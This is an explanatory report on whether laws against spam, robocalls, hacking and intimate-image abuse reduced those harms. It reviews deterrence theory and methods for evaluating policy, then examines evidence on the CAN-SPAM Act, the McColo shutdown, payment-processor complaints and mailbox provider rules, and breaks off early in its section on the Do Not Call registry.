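# Did Laws Against Spam, Robocalls, Hacking, Revenge Porn and Deepfakes Reduce Them?

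## How to tell whether a law reduced an online harm

Computers and telephone networks made certain harms easy to commit. One person with a script can send a million emails, dial a hundred thousand numbers, try stolen passwords on a whole company or paste a stranger's face onto a naked body. Since the 1980s legislators have responded with criminal penalties, rules for businesses and duties on the companies that carry the traffic. It is hard to measure whether those laws reduced the harms, because the harms tend to grow with the technology whatever the law does, and many victims never report what happened to anyone who keeps count.

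The main American laws were passed between 1986 and 2025. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made breaking into computers a federal crime. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 set rules for commercial email, and the national Do Not Call registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers must not call, opened the same year. The TRACED Act of 2019 responded to automated calls, or robocalls, by pushing phone companies to verify the numbers that callers display. Most state laws against sharing intimate images without consent ("revenge porn") date from 2013 or later, and 48 states had one by 2023, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). The first state laws on deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings of real people made or altered with AI, date from 2019. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made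 it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them after notice.

### Three ways a law can work

The most familiar way a law reduces harm is deterrence, in which people refrain from an act because they expect the authorities to catch and punish them. But a law can also work on people who never meant to break one. A business that makes unwanted calls because its competitors do will usually stop once the rules forbid it, even if no court convicts anyone. The size of this effect depends on who was causing the harm. Suppose a town receives 100 unwanted calls a day, 40 from ordinary businesses and 60 from swindlers. If every business obeys a new rule and every swindler ignores it, the law cuts unwanted calls by 40 percent but does not reduce fraud. The choice of harm measure, the quantity used to represent the harm, can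 therefore determine whether the law is judged a success.

The remaining way is to put the duty on a company the offender has to go through, such as a phone carrier, web host, payment processor or social platform. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, named this gatekeeper liability, meaning liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A gatekeeper can block a call without knowing who placed it and, unlike many online offenders, usually has an address and assets within a court's reach. The weakness is that offenders may be able to switch to another company.

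One law can have several effects at once, which makes them hard to separate. Within a week of the House of Representatives passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a service provider cut off MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, and the site closed. CivitAI, a platform for AI image generation, changed its policies because it expected closer scrutiny. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro add that nobody has confirmed that the Act caused the closure.

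### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which a person offends if the expected value is higher than that of spending the same time and effort elsewhere. If Y is the gain, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction and U is the value the person puts on a sum of money, the expected value of the offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

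Suppose a spammer cares only about average earnings and can make $2,000 from a campaign or $500 from honest work in the same week. If the chance of being convicted and fined $50,000 is 1 in 100, the expected fine is $500. The campaign is then worth $1,500 on average, so the spammer sends the emails. Quadrupling the fine to $200,000 raises the expected fine to $2,000. The campaign is then worth nothing on average, so the spammer takes the honest work. Quadrupling the chance of conviction to 4 in 100 while keeping the fine at $50,000 has the same effect.

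If raising the fine deters as much as raising the chance of conviction by the same proportion, a legislature should prefer the bigger fine, because it costs almost nothing to enact, while hiring investigators costs money. Becker concluded that if people are neutral toward risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few people and punish them extremely harshly. But people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and people who dislike risk respond more to its size.

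Criminologists have mostly concluded that the probability of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Nagin argues more specifically in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more than anything that happens afterward. One study he relies on looked for a drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when adult courts take over and penalties jump, and found almost none. Another found that young men thought jail for car theft was more likely once they reached the age of majority, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but it found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to.

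Nagin offers reasons for the pattern. Much of what offenders suffer is informal, such as the censure of friends and family or lost standing, and an arrest can bring it on whatever the sentence. Adding years to an already long sentence also deters little. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced a third-strike sentence, but the cost of terms of 25 years or more was probably far above the value of the crimes avoided. A penalty has to seem likely, but it also has to be somewhat severe. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

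Potential offenders also have to know about a law for it to deter them. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, says harsher sentences deter weakly partly because offenders don't know the sanctions for particular crimes. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, emphasizes the perceived certainty of punishment and calls deterrence a costly way to get minor gains in compliance.

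An online offender is punished only if the case gets through many steps, and it can fail at each one. Suppose victims of one kind of image abuse report 1 case in 5 to the police, the police identify the culprit in 1 in 4 of those cases, and 1 in 5 of the identified culprits is convicted. The chance of conviction is then 1 in 100. A law that doubles the maximum sentence changes none of these probabilities. A law that makes platforms hand over account records, and so doubles the rate of identification, raises the chance that a culprit is identified from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. Based on the criminologists' evidence, the second law should reduce the abuse more.

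That evidence comes mostly from street crime and from drunk or reckless people whom local police can catch, so it may not apply to online harms. Png and Wang (2007), in *The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers*, raised the same concern about economic research, which had mostly studied murder, assault and burglary. They also warned that news of a prosecution may deter hackers only until they forget it.

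### Why raw counts mislead

Counting a harm before and after a law, the obvious way to test the law, can mislead in three ways. The examples below use invented numbers.

Police reports of a harm can rise after a law even when the harm falls. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in the year before a law and victims report 10% of them, so the police record 100. The law gives the harm a name, officers learn to take complaints seriously, and the following year victims report 18.75% of 800 incidents, so the police record 150. Reports have risen by half while the harm has fallen by a fifth, because the reporting rate, the share of incidents that victims report, has gone up. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) warn in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that a change in how officials collect routine data can bias the result, especially when it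 coincides with the policy. Surveys that ask people directly what happened to them avoid part of the problem. So do honeypots, which are phone numbers, email addresses or computers set up only to record unwanted contact or attacks, because they don't rely on victims to report incidents.

Growth can also hide a law's success. Suppose a harm rises from 100 before a law to 120 a year later, while comparable harms that the law did not cover rise from 100 to 150. If the regulated harm would otherwise have grown as they did, it would have reached 150, so 120 is a 20% reduction. The 150 is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the law. It can't be observed, so all serious research designs estimate it, and they differ in where they get the estimate.

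A law can also move a harm to another place, method or platform, which is called displacement. If a law leads one site to remove abusive material, and its weekly abusive posts fall by 30 while a rival site's rise by 25, the net fall is 5. Someone who watches only the first site will report a fall six times as large as the real one. Callers can also switch to text messages, and even a complete count of calls will miss that change.

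### Estimating what would have happened

An interrupted time series estimates what would have happened without a law by extending the trend from the months before it. The analyst then checks whether the later months depart from that trend in level, slope or both. The usual model is Y = a + bT + cX + dX(T − L), where Y is the harm in month T, L is the month the law begins, and X is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The pre-law trend is b, the jump when the law begins is c, and the change in slope is d. Suppose complaints rise by 10 a month and reach 500 just before a law. In the law's first month there are 450, and after that they rise by 4 a month. The old trend predicted 510 for the first month, so c is −60, and d is −6. By the twelfth month there are 494 complaints, compared with the 620 the old trend predicted. A simple before-and-after comparison of 500 with 494 would show a drop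 of only 6.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data, they estimate that admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The case suits the design unusually well because the ban had a clear starting date and the heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so an effect should appear at once. But hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic blood test over the same years, which could have changed the count by itself. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law and that nothing else disturbed the series at the same moment. Analysts must also decide in advance what shape the effect should take, because choosing a shape to fit the data will produce apparent effects from noise.

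Internet laws rarely have such a clear date from which to measure their effects. For the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used 28 April 2025, when the House passed the bill, because its enactment was nearly certain by then. But a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act had fallen on 16 March, and the website MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May. They could estimate the combined effect of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure, but not separate the two.

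A comparison group helps account for shocks that hit everyone. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change where the law did not apply from the change where it did. If victim reports go from 200 to 220 in a state with a new law and from 150 to 190 in a state without one, the estimated effect is 20 − 40, or −20 reports. The two states may start at different levels, but the method assumes that reports would have changed by the same amount in both without the law. This assumption is known as parallel trends.

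No one can test that assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened in the first state without its law, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) sets out formally. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. This check is sensible, but parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold, according to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025). With few years of data, the check may also miss a real divergence, so *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) recommends reporting its statistical power along with its result.

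The unit of measurement can matter just as much. Suppose a small site covered by a law grows from 100 posts to 120, while a large uncovered site grows from 1,000 to 1,200. Both grew 20%, which suggests the law had no effect, but the small site added 180 fewer posts, which suggests the law reduced them. Trends that are parallel in percentages are not parallel in counts, so researchers comparing platforms of very different sizes need to justify the scale they use.

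States passed their intimate-image laws in different years, which makes the laws' effects harder to estimate. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that the regressions researchers long used for such cases can give estimates of the wrong sign. In an invented example, State A passes its law in 2014, and its harm falls from 100 to 90 that year and to 80 the next. State B passes its law in 2015, and its harm falls from 100 to 95 that year. Both laws reduced the harm, but an estimate that uses A as the comparison for B in 2015 subtracts A's fall of 10 from B's fall of 5 and wrongly shows that B's law raised the harm by 5. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each state only with states that have no law yet.

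When a law covers only one state or site and no other resembles it closely enough, researchers can use synthetic control, which combines several unaffected units into one comparison. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes this comparison as a weighted average, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, chosen so that the average resembles the affected unit before the law. Suppose the affected state had 70 incidents before the law and two others had 50 and 100. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 70. If the two others later have 60 and 120 incidents, the weighted average predicts 84 for the affected state without the law, so an actual count of 77 gives an estimated effect of −7. In practice, analysts match a whole run of earlier values and other characteristics, because a single number is easy to match. The method assumes that the match would have lasted without the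 law and that the law did not affect the comparison units.

That last condition is the most troublesome for online harms, because displacement breaks it. In the earlier example, one site lost 30 posts while its rival gained 25, a net fall of 5. Using the rival as the comparison would give an estimated effect of −30 − 25, or −55. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) develops a correction for cases where only a few of the comparison units are affected. A simpler precaution is to choose comparisons that the offenders would not move to, and to count the likely destinations separately.

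### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when the law had no effect. A result that isn't significant can mean that the law did nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. For example, two evaluations might both report no significant effect. One estimates a fall of 15%, with a plausible range from a 40% fall to a 10% rise. The other estimates a fall of 1%, with a range from a 3% fall to a 1% rise. The second is good evidence that the law changed little. The first doesn't show that the law failed, because it is compatible with a 40% fall. Short data series and small effects make the first kind of result common.

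In synthetic control studies, having too few comparison units can make it impossible for any effect to be statistically significant. The analyst repeats the analysis as if each comparison unit had been the one under the law, then checks how extreme the real result is among all the results. With ten units in total, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had exactly ten units for the message board 4chan, so they counted 0.10 as significant. Under the usual 5% threshold, no change on 4chan could have been significant, however large.

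## CAN-SPAM and unsolicited email

President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. Many people feared at the time that spam would destabilize the whole email system, according to the Federal Trade Commission's 2005 report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act*.

The Act let marketers keep sending unsolicited commercial email if they followed certain rules, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) explained. The message header, which records the sender and the route, had to be accurate, and the subject line could not mislead. Marketers had to identify the message as an advertisement, give their postal address, offer a working way to opt out and honor opt-out requests within ten business days. Congress did not require a national "Do Not Email" list like the one for telemarketing calls.

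Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue violators, and the Act created five new federal crimes. FindLaw's *How's Your Spam Today?* notes that spam recipients could not sue under the Act, either alone or as a class. The Act also overrode state laws specific to commercial email, except those aimed at fraud or deception.

Under CAN-SPAM, a spammer who added a postal address and a working unsubscribe link could send as many messages as before. Even full compliance might not have reduced spam, so it makes sense to measure compliance separately from volume.

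### What happened in January 2004

Kigerl (2009) measured both in *CAN SPAM Act*, using 2,071,965 spam messages from one public archive, dated February 1998 to December 2008. The archive's owner had set up bait email addresses, a form of honeypot, and kept whatever arrived. Kigerl wrote software to check each message for the phrases "opt-out", "opt out" or "unsubscribe", for text that looked like a street address, and for a subject line sharing at least one significant word with the body. The software also looked up the country of the sending computer. Kigerl grouped the messages by month and ran an interrupted time series on each of five measures, with the break at 1 January 2004.

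The ranges below follow from the coefficients and standard errors that Kigerl reports.

| Measure | Estimated change | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages received | −12% | −55% to +69% | 0.69 |
| Share with opt-out wording | −5.4 points | −11.3 to +0.5 | 0.075 |
| Share with a postal address | +0.2 points | −0.2 to +0.6 | 0.35 |
| Share with a matching subject line | −8.7 points | −16.1 to −1.3 | 0.022 |
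| Share sent from the United States | +2.6 points | −9.0 to +14.2 | 0.67 |

Kigerl concluded that the Act had "no observable impact on the amount of spam sent", but the study could have detected only a very large effect. Its estimated coefficient for spam volume is −0.132 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.335. That is consistent with the law immediately halving spam or increasing it by half.

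The range is so wide because the test appears to rest on a single month. Spam in the archive was growing by about 7% a month on average, so Kigerl analyzed monthly growth instead of the level. The standard error is almost exactly the size of an ordinary monthly swing in the series, as one would expect if the model compares growth in January 2004 alone with average growth in all the other months. Volume fell by about 6% that month when the usual pattern predicted a 7% rise, but swings of that size were routine. For the result to be statistically significant, volume would have had to be little more than half the predicted figure.

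A test like that can't detect a gradual effect. Prosecutors needed time to bring cases, and spammers needed time to hear about them, so a law that worked by deterrence would probably have slowed the growth of spam over a year or two. Kigerl does not report a comparison of average monthly growth before and after 2004, which by the same arithmetic would have had a standard error of about 0.06.

The archive also depends on what one collector happened to receive. In 2006 its owner began accepting mail sent to misspelled addresses, which caused a huge spike, mostly of duplicates. Kigerl compared the monthly counts with 479,701,868 messages that the Federal Trade Commission collected from 2000 to 2007 and found a correlation of 0.81. This supports the general trend, but any two series that rise steeply over the same years will correlate, so it is little evidence that they agree about January 2004.

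The compliance results are more informative. The share of messages with opt-out wording most likely fell, from roughly 13% to 7%, and the range of estimates rules out an increase of more than about half a percentage point. Hardly any messages had a postal address before or after the Act. These estimates are precise enough to exclude much improvement, so the study gives real evidence that the spammers in the archive ignored these two requirements.

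The only significant result, the fall in accurate subject lines, is the least trustworthy. When a person checked fifty messages, the software's subject-line judgments agreed with the human ones only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The opt-out check scored 0.9 and the address check 0.73. Kigerl also notes that subject-line accuracy had been falling since early 2002, well before Congress acted. Five independent tests of a law that does nothing would also have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

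The location result is weak for a different reason. Spammers can forge the header lines that show where a message came from, and Kigerl's software could not filter out the forgeries. Kigerl calls the location result inconclusive.

### Prosecutions and the spam that followed

A study that only compares spam before and after the law took effect in 2004 can't distinguish a law that officials enforce from one they neglect. Kigerl later measured enforcement month by month. *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2014) extended the data to 5,490,905 messages received between March 1998 and November 2013 and added controls for economic and technological change. The journal version, *Deterring Spammers*, used thirteen measures of enforcement taken from news articles.

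In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) found that months with more ongoing trials, more convictions, or more days spent by spammers in detention were followed by months with less spam. Fines made no difference, which Kigerl attributes to spammers' large incomes. However, more news articles about spammers being detained predicted more spam. Kigerl's explanation is that short jail terms embolden other spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

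These findings call for caution because the dissertation compared 17 measures of spamming with 11 measures of enforcement, public opinion and attention, making 187 pairings. If none of them reflected a real effect, about nine would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. The evidence is stronger for the volume of spam alone, where chance would produce fewer than one false positive on average and Kigerl reports at least four associations. But these associations are not independent evidence, because a single big case can lead to a trial, a conviction, a jail term and a burst of news coverage, so one coincidence in timing could produce all four.

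The emboldening effect may come from that overlap as well. Detention reports and days in detention rise and fall together, and a regression that includes both can easily give them opposite signs, even if neither has the effect its sign suggests. News coverage is also an imperfect record of enforcement, because reporters may write more about arrests when spam is bad. More spam could then cause more coverage.

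Even if the link between detention and spam is real, deterrence may not explain it. Jailed spammers can't send spam, so when a few people send much of it, locking up one of them could lower the next month's total without frightening anyone else. Spam would fall either way, but only deterrence would suggest that a few more prosecutions could discourage thousands of spammers.

Spammers may also have moved beyond the reach of American courts. *Email spam origins* (2016) tested this on the same 5,490,905 messages and found that more ongoing trials and more media attention predicted less spam linked to the United States. The largest effect was on the share of spam using American domain names. A spammer can register a new domain abroad in a few minutes, so part of that drop is probably spam that moved to foreign domains.

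### Honest marketers and outlaw spammers

The Federal Trade Commission had declared the Act a success years before this work. In the press release for its 2005 report, it said that vigorous law enforcement had deterred spammers and that consumers were getting less spam than in 2003. By then the Commission, the Justice Department, the states and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases.

Its best evidence concerned compliance. Commission staff found that all 100 leading online retailers they studied told recipients about their right to opt out and gave them a way to do it. When the staff opted out, 89% of the companies honored the request. Chief Marketer's *FTC* reports that Lydia Parnes, the Commission's consumer protection director, told reporters that 66% of the opt-out links in commercial email had not worked before the Act. Comparing the two figures does not show the Act's effect,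 because the 66% covers commercial email in general and the 89% covers only large, well-known retailers, which may have honored opt-outs in 2003 too.

The evidence on volume was thinner. The Federal Trade Commission cited the filtering company MX Logic, which found that spam made up 67% of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005, a 9% drop from a year earlier. But the Commission's report also includes figures from another filtering firm, MessageLabs, which measured a spam rate of 63% when the Act passed. That rate climbed until July 2004 and was back to 65% a year later, so it was about the same after the Act's first 18 months as at the start. In surveys, the share of people annoyed by spam fell from 77% in February 2004 to 67% in January 2005, but the Act was already in force at the time of the first survey, so the decline doesn't show a change from before the Act.

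The Commission also reported that less spam was reaching inboxes in Canada and Finland. The more likely reason is that filters were improving everywhere, though American enforcement could also have helped other countries, because spam crosses borders. Parnes said the law's share of the progress was "very difficult to parse out" from the effect of technology.

Meanwhile, a smaller share of the spam that people received complied with the law. Grimes (2007), whose results Kigerl summarizes, checked samples of unsolicited commercial messages for a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. Six months after the Act took effect, 14.3% of the messages met all three requirements. Two years later, 5.7% did. The main weaknesses of this evidence are that the messages came from a handful of accounts and that nobody had measured compliance before the Act. Kigerl also objects that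 about 1,100 messages may be too few for a problem on this scale, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

Both sets of findings can be correct, because they describe different senders. A big retailer has a brand and assets to protect and an address where it can be served with court papers, and complying with the new rules cost it little. The people who flooded Kigerl's bait addresses did not have these concerns. In 2005 the Commission drew the same distinction between legitimate marketers and "outlaw" spammers, who hide their identities and ignore the law.

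Grimes's figure could have fallen even if no sender stopped complying. Suppose 143 of 1,000 messages comply at first. If the compliant senders go on sending 143 while the others increase their output from 857 to 2,366, the compliant share drops to 5.7%. Working opt-outs also lower the figure. Someone who unsubscribes from every honest mailing list is left with mail from senders who ignore such requests, so the better the law works on honest senders, the less compliance a sample of that person's inbox will show.

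The same division between legitimate marketers and outlaws explains why the Federal Trade Commission opposed requiring a label such as "ADV:" in the subject line of every unsolicited advertisement, a rule Congress had asked it to consider. In another 2005 report, the Commission argued that legitimate marketers would probably use the label and outlaws almost certainly would not, so filters set to catch it would remove the honest advertisements and let the fraudulent ones through. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented. He accepted that labels would do little about fraud but thought consumers should still have an easy way to sort or delete lawful advertising.

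### Filters

Email had improved for users by 2005 largely because providers were stopping spam before it reached inboxes. The Commission ordered nine internet providers, which together held over 60% of the consumer email market, to describe how they dealt with spam. Some said they rejected more than 80% of incoming email at the moment of connection because it came from addresses they knew sent spam. They then filtered the rest by scoring its content. America Online reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

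Providers also began to stop spam at its source. Between 60% and 80% of spam came from "zombies", home computers that criminals had infected and were controlling remotely. A zombie could avoid its provider's checks by sending messages straight out through port 25, the channel that mail servers use to exchange messages. Providers closed that channel to ordinary customers, which forced zombies to send through the provider's own server, and then limited how many messages each customer could send. One provider that did both said that the share of spam leaving its network through zombies fell almost to zero in 2004. This is the company's own account, and thousands of other providers may not have done the same.

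Filtering reduces the spam people see but not the amount sent. It may even encourage spammers to send more, since they need a certain number of messages to get through. Kigerl cites one spam operation in which only 1 in 12.5 million messages led to a sale. The years after 2004 therefore look like a failure when measured by messages sent, but much better when measured by messages that reached an inbox.

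The Act helped filters a little. One of the two computer scientists the Commission hired to assess it wrote, in *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, that the Act made unwanted mail easier to block if the senders complied. Blocking mail from senders who did not comply depended on technology, which had limited effect on those who took steps to evade it.

### The McColo disconnection

The clearest fall in spam on record came when McColo, a Californian hosting company, lost its internet connection on 11 November 2008, and the fall had little to do with spam legislation. McColo's customers included the operators of several large botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. Complaints had achieved nothing, but the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the *Washington Post* investigated the company and showed them the results. The botnets lost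 contact with their controllers and stopped sending spam.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped as soon as McColo went offline, while ordinary email, which serves as a comparison group, stayed at its usual 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. The effect varied a good deal by type of spam. The provider rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

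Reports at the time put the worldwide fall in spam at between half and three quarters. A drop to one third of the previous level would be −1.10 on Kigerl's logarithmic scale, well outside ordinary monthly swings. Even Kigerl's noisy test could therefore have detected a drop that large in January 2004. This sets a rough upper limit on the Act's immediate effect, but not on its later effects.

The drop in spam did not last everywhere. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) tracked Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, by a quirk in how its infected machines opened connections. Srizbi sent 30% to 45% of all spam received by a company in Tokyo in the spring and summer of 2008. By early 2009 its share was between 2% and 8%, and the company's total spam had dropped from 25.1 million messages in June 2008 to 10.9 million in January 2009. More than four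 months after the shutdown, spam at the company was still about half its peak. But at a site on a research network, it was almost back to its old level by April 2009.

Google's figures show the same recovery on a larger scale. *Spam levels recover* (Martin 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and returned to its previous level by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. Google's researchers thought that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid attention. Cutting off McColo took away equipment that spammers had rented, but they could find another supplier.

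### Cutting off the money

Most spam is advertising, so spammers make no money if customers can't pay. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the sale and found that three banks handled the card payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to process payments for counterfeit drugs takes weeks.

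In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested whether this was the weak point. For two years they bought goods from 40 "affiliate programs", businesses that sell counterfeit drugs or software and pay spammers a commission, typically 40% of each drug sale. They recorded which merchant account, the bank account through which a seller takes card payments, received the money. Over the same period, brand owners also made purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. The accounts named in complaints nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

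For every account that had gone out of use, the researchers checked whether they could still buy from the same program. Among the 48 accounts that had drawn complaints, 69% of the programs had moved to a different bank and 21% accepted no further purchases. Among the 185 accounts without complaints, the shares were 46% and 18%. Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million that the old bank held back. It is much less clear that complaints put sellers out of business, since the share that accepted no further purchases was only three percentage points higher among accounts with complaints.

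The gap was wider for counterfeit software, where 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sales, compared with 8 of 44 without. These numbers are small, but other evidence supports them. One program selling counterfeit software told its spammers to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote a little later that all such programs had closed. The brand owner behind those complaints had pursued every program and every new account it opened. Drug sellers faced less consistent pressure, and only 4 of 32 accounts with complaints led to no further sales, a lower rate than for those without.

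Drug sellers found ways around the complaints. Some labeled their card transactions as groceries or cosmetics, and some replaced branded drugs with generic ones so that the brand owner would have no grounds to complain. Others demanded a copy of the customer's identity card to keep out undercover buyers. This last defense reduced sales, and one affiliate said only about 10% of orders were now going through.

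McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' access to payments, which does not establish that people received less spam. A spammer who loses a client that sells software can advertise something else. The effort was also not purely private. The White House's coordinator for intellectual property enforcement had helped negotiate the complaint system, which depended on trademark rights that the law already gave brand owners. The banks acted as gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and card-network fines provided the threat that a statute might otherwise have supplied.

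### Mailbox providers as regulators

Since 2024, email providers have enforced rules that resemble the Act's, with a much quicker penalty. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate their email (prove that it comes from the domain it claims), make it easy to unsubscribe, and avoid sending unwanted or unsolicited email. The last requirement goes beyond the Act, which allows unsolicited mail. Yahoo introduced similar requirements. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, and messages that break the rules now face delays or rejection.

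These rules seem to have changed what senders do. An earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules, the number fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion messages in that year, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Both companies have an interest in reporting success, since Google is assessing its own policy and Valimail sells authentication services.

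A fall in unauthenticated email also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in spam, because authentication proves only who owns the sending domain, and a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it properly. Some of the 265 billion messages were probably legitimate mail whose senders later fixed their settings, and others were probably forgeries that no longer get through. The published totals don't separate the two. Authentication does reliably tie mail to a fixed identity that filters can track, so a sender who annoys people can't simply use someone else's good reputation.

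Like other gatekeepers, a mailbox provider can refuse a message without finding the sender. The drawback, which the Act avoids, is that a private company decides what counts as unwanted, and a legitimate sender blocked by mistake ordinarily cannot go to court.

### Spam and enforcement today

Spam made up 45% of all email in 2003, the year Congress passed the Act, according to a figure quoted by Kigerl. A Microsoft estimate from 2009 put it as high as 97%, and Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* put it at 44.99% worldwide in 2025. These figures come from different companies with different customers and definitions, and Kaspersky (2026) includes phishing and malicious messages in its count. They support only the rough statement that spam's share of email rose enormously after the Act and has since fallen a long way. They don't show that the Act caused the decline, because so much else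 changed. The share can also fall while the number of spam messages rises, if legitimate email grows faster. In 2025, 32.5% of spam came from Russia, where an American civil penalty has little force.

The Act's maximum penalty is $53,088 per unlawful email in 2026, up from $51,744 in 2024, according to *CAN-SPAM Compliance*, a guide from the email marketing company Sender. Actual settlements are far below the legal maximum. In 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million for flooding potential customers with email and failing to honor opt-outs, which the Commission called its largest CAN-SPAM penalty, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action*. That amount equals the maximum penalty for 57 emails at the 2024 rate.

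The companies that pay are mostly ones the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can find easily. In 2023 a unit of the credit bureau Experian paid $650,000 over marketing emails that gave customers no way to opt out, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Fines Experian Unit for Spamming Consumers* (2023). Many of those customers had signed up only to freeze their credit. In an earlier case, the FTC fined the email marketer Yesmail $50,717 because its spam filter had discarded unsubscribe requests. Cases like these probably encourage large companies to obey the law, and they affect email that people find annoying, but they don't reach the operators of botnets.

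### Would an opt-in law do better?

Unlike the United States, most countries with anti-spam laws require marketers to get a person's consent before sending anything, the magazine CFO reported. Canada's law, in force since 2014, has this opt-in rule. John Reid of Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks spammers, called the American version "a joke law" and told the magazine that it let people spam as long as they met certain criteria.

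The evidence on how senders behave suggests that an opt-in rule would stop a good deal of unwanted advertising from legitimate companies, because they would mostly obey it, as Kigerl argues in recommending one for the United States. It would also spare people from having to unsubscribe from each sender. Outlaw spammers already break the opt-out rule, so a stricter rule would not deter them unless it also made them easier to catch.

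Kigerl's own studies can't test that prediction because they cover only the American law. Bait addresses are also poorly suited to measuring the effect. They have never been used to buy anything or join a mailing list, so they receive little of the ordinary marketing that an opt-in law would be most likely to reduce. A fair evaluation would track the inboxes of real people in a country that switched to opt-in and in similar countries that did not, and would count email from identifiable companies separately.

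## The Do Not Call registry and telemarketing

CAN-SPAM makes people opt out of email one sender at a time. Federal rules once treated sales calls the same way, requiring each telemarketer to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call. The FTC came to think these lists were ineffective and burdened consumers. On 27 June 2003 it opened a single national list, and within a year people had registered 62 million phone numbers.

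### How the registry works

Registering a number is free. Telemarketers download the registered numbers by area code and delete them from their calling lists. At first they had to do this every three months, but since January 2005 the limit has been 31 days, so a newly registered number can still receive lawful sales calls for about a month. Telemarketers get the first five area codes free. From 1 October 2026 each additional one costs $85 a year, and the whole country costs $23,425 (Rijo 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call fees*). In the registry's early years, telemarketers that called registered numbers risked fines of up to $11,000 per violation.

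The rules exempt charities, political fundraisers and survey companies. A business can also call its own customers for 18 months after a purchase and three months after an inquiry, unless they tell it to stop. People on the registry can therefore still get many legal calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies and shares enforcement of the registry, had opened 99 investigations by the end of 2004 and closed 54 of them because the calls were not legally actionable. Some people who complained had not realized they had a business relationship with the caller.

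Dishonest callers can also disguise sales calls as exempt ones. The FTC accused FMFG, which sold adjustable beds, of opening its sales calls with a fake survey of people's sleep habits. A court ordered the company to pay a $900,000 penalty in 2007.

### What registered people remembered

The FTC aimed to cut unwanted calls to registered people by about 80%, a figure based on anecdotal evidence from Missouri's state list. The Government Accountability Office's *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* (2005) concluded that the FTC could not measure its progress because nobody knew how many calls people had received before the registry opened.

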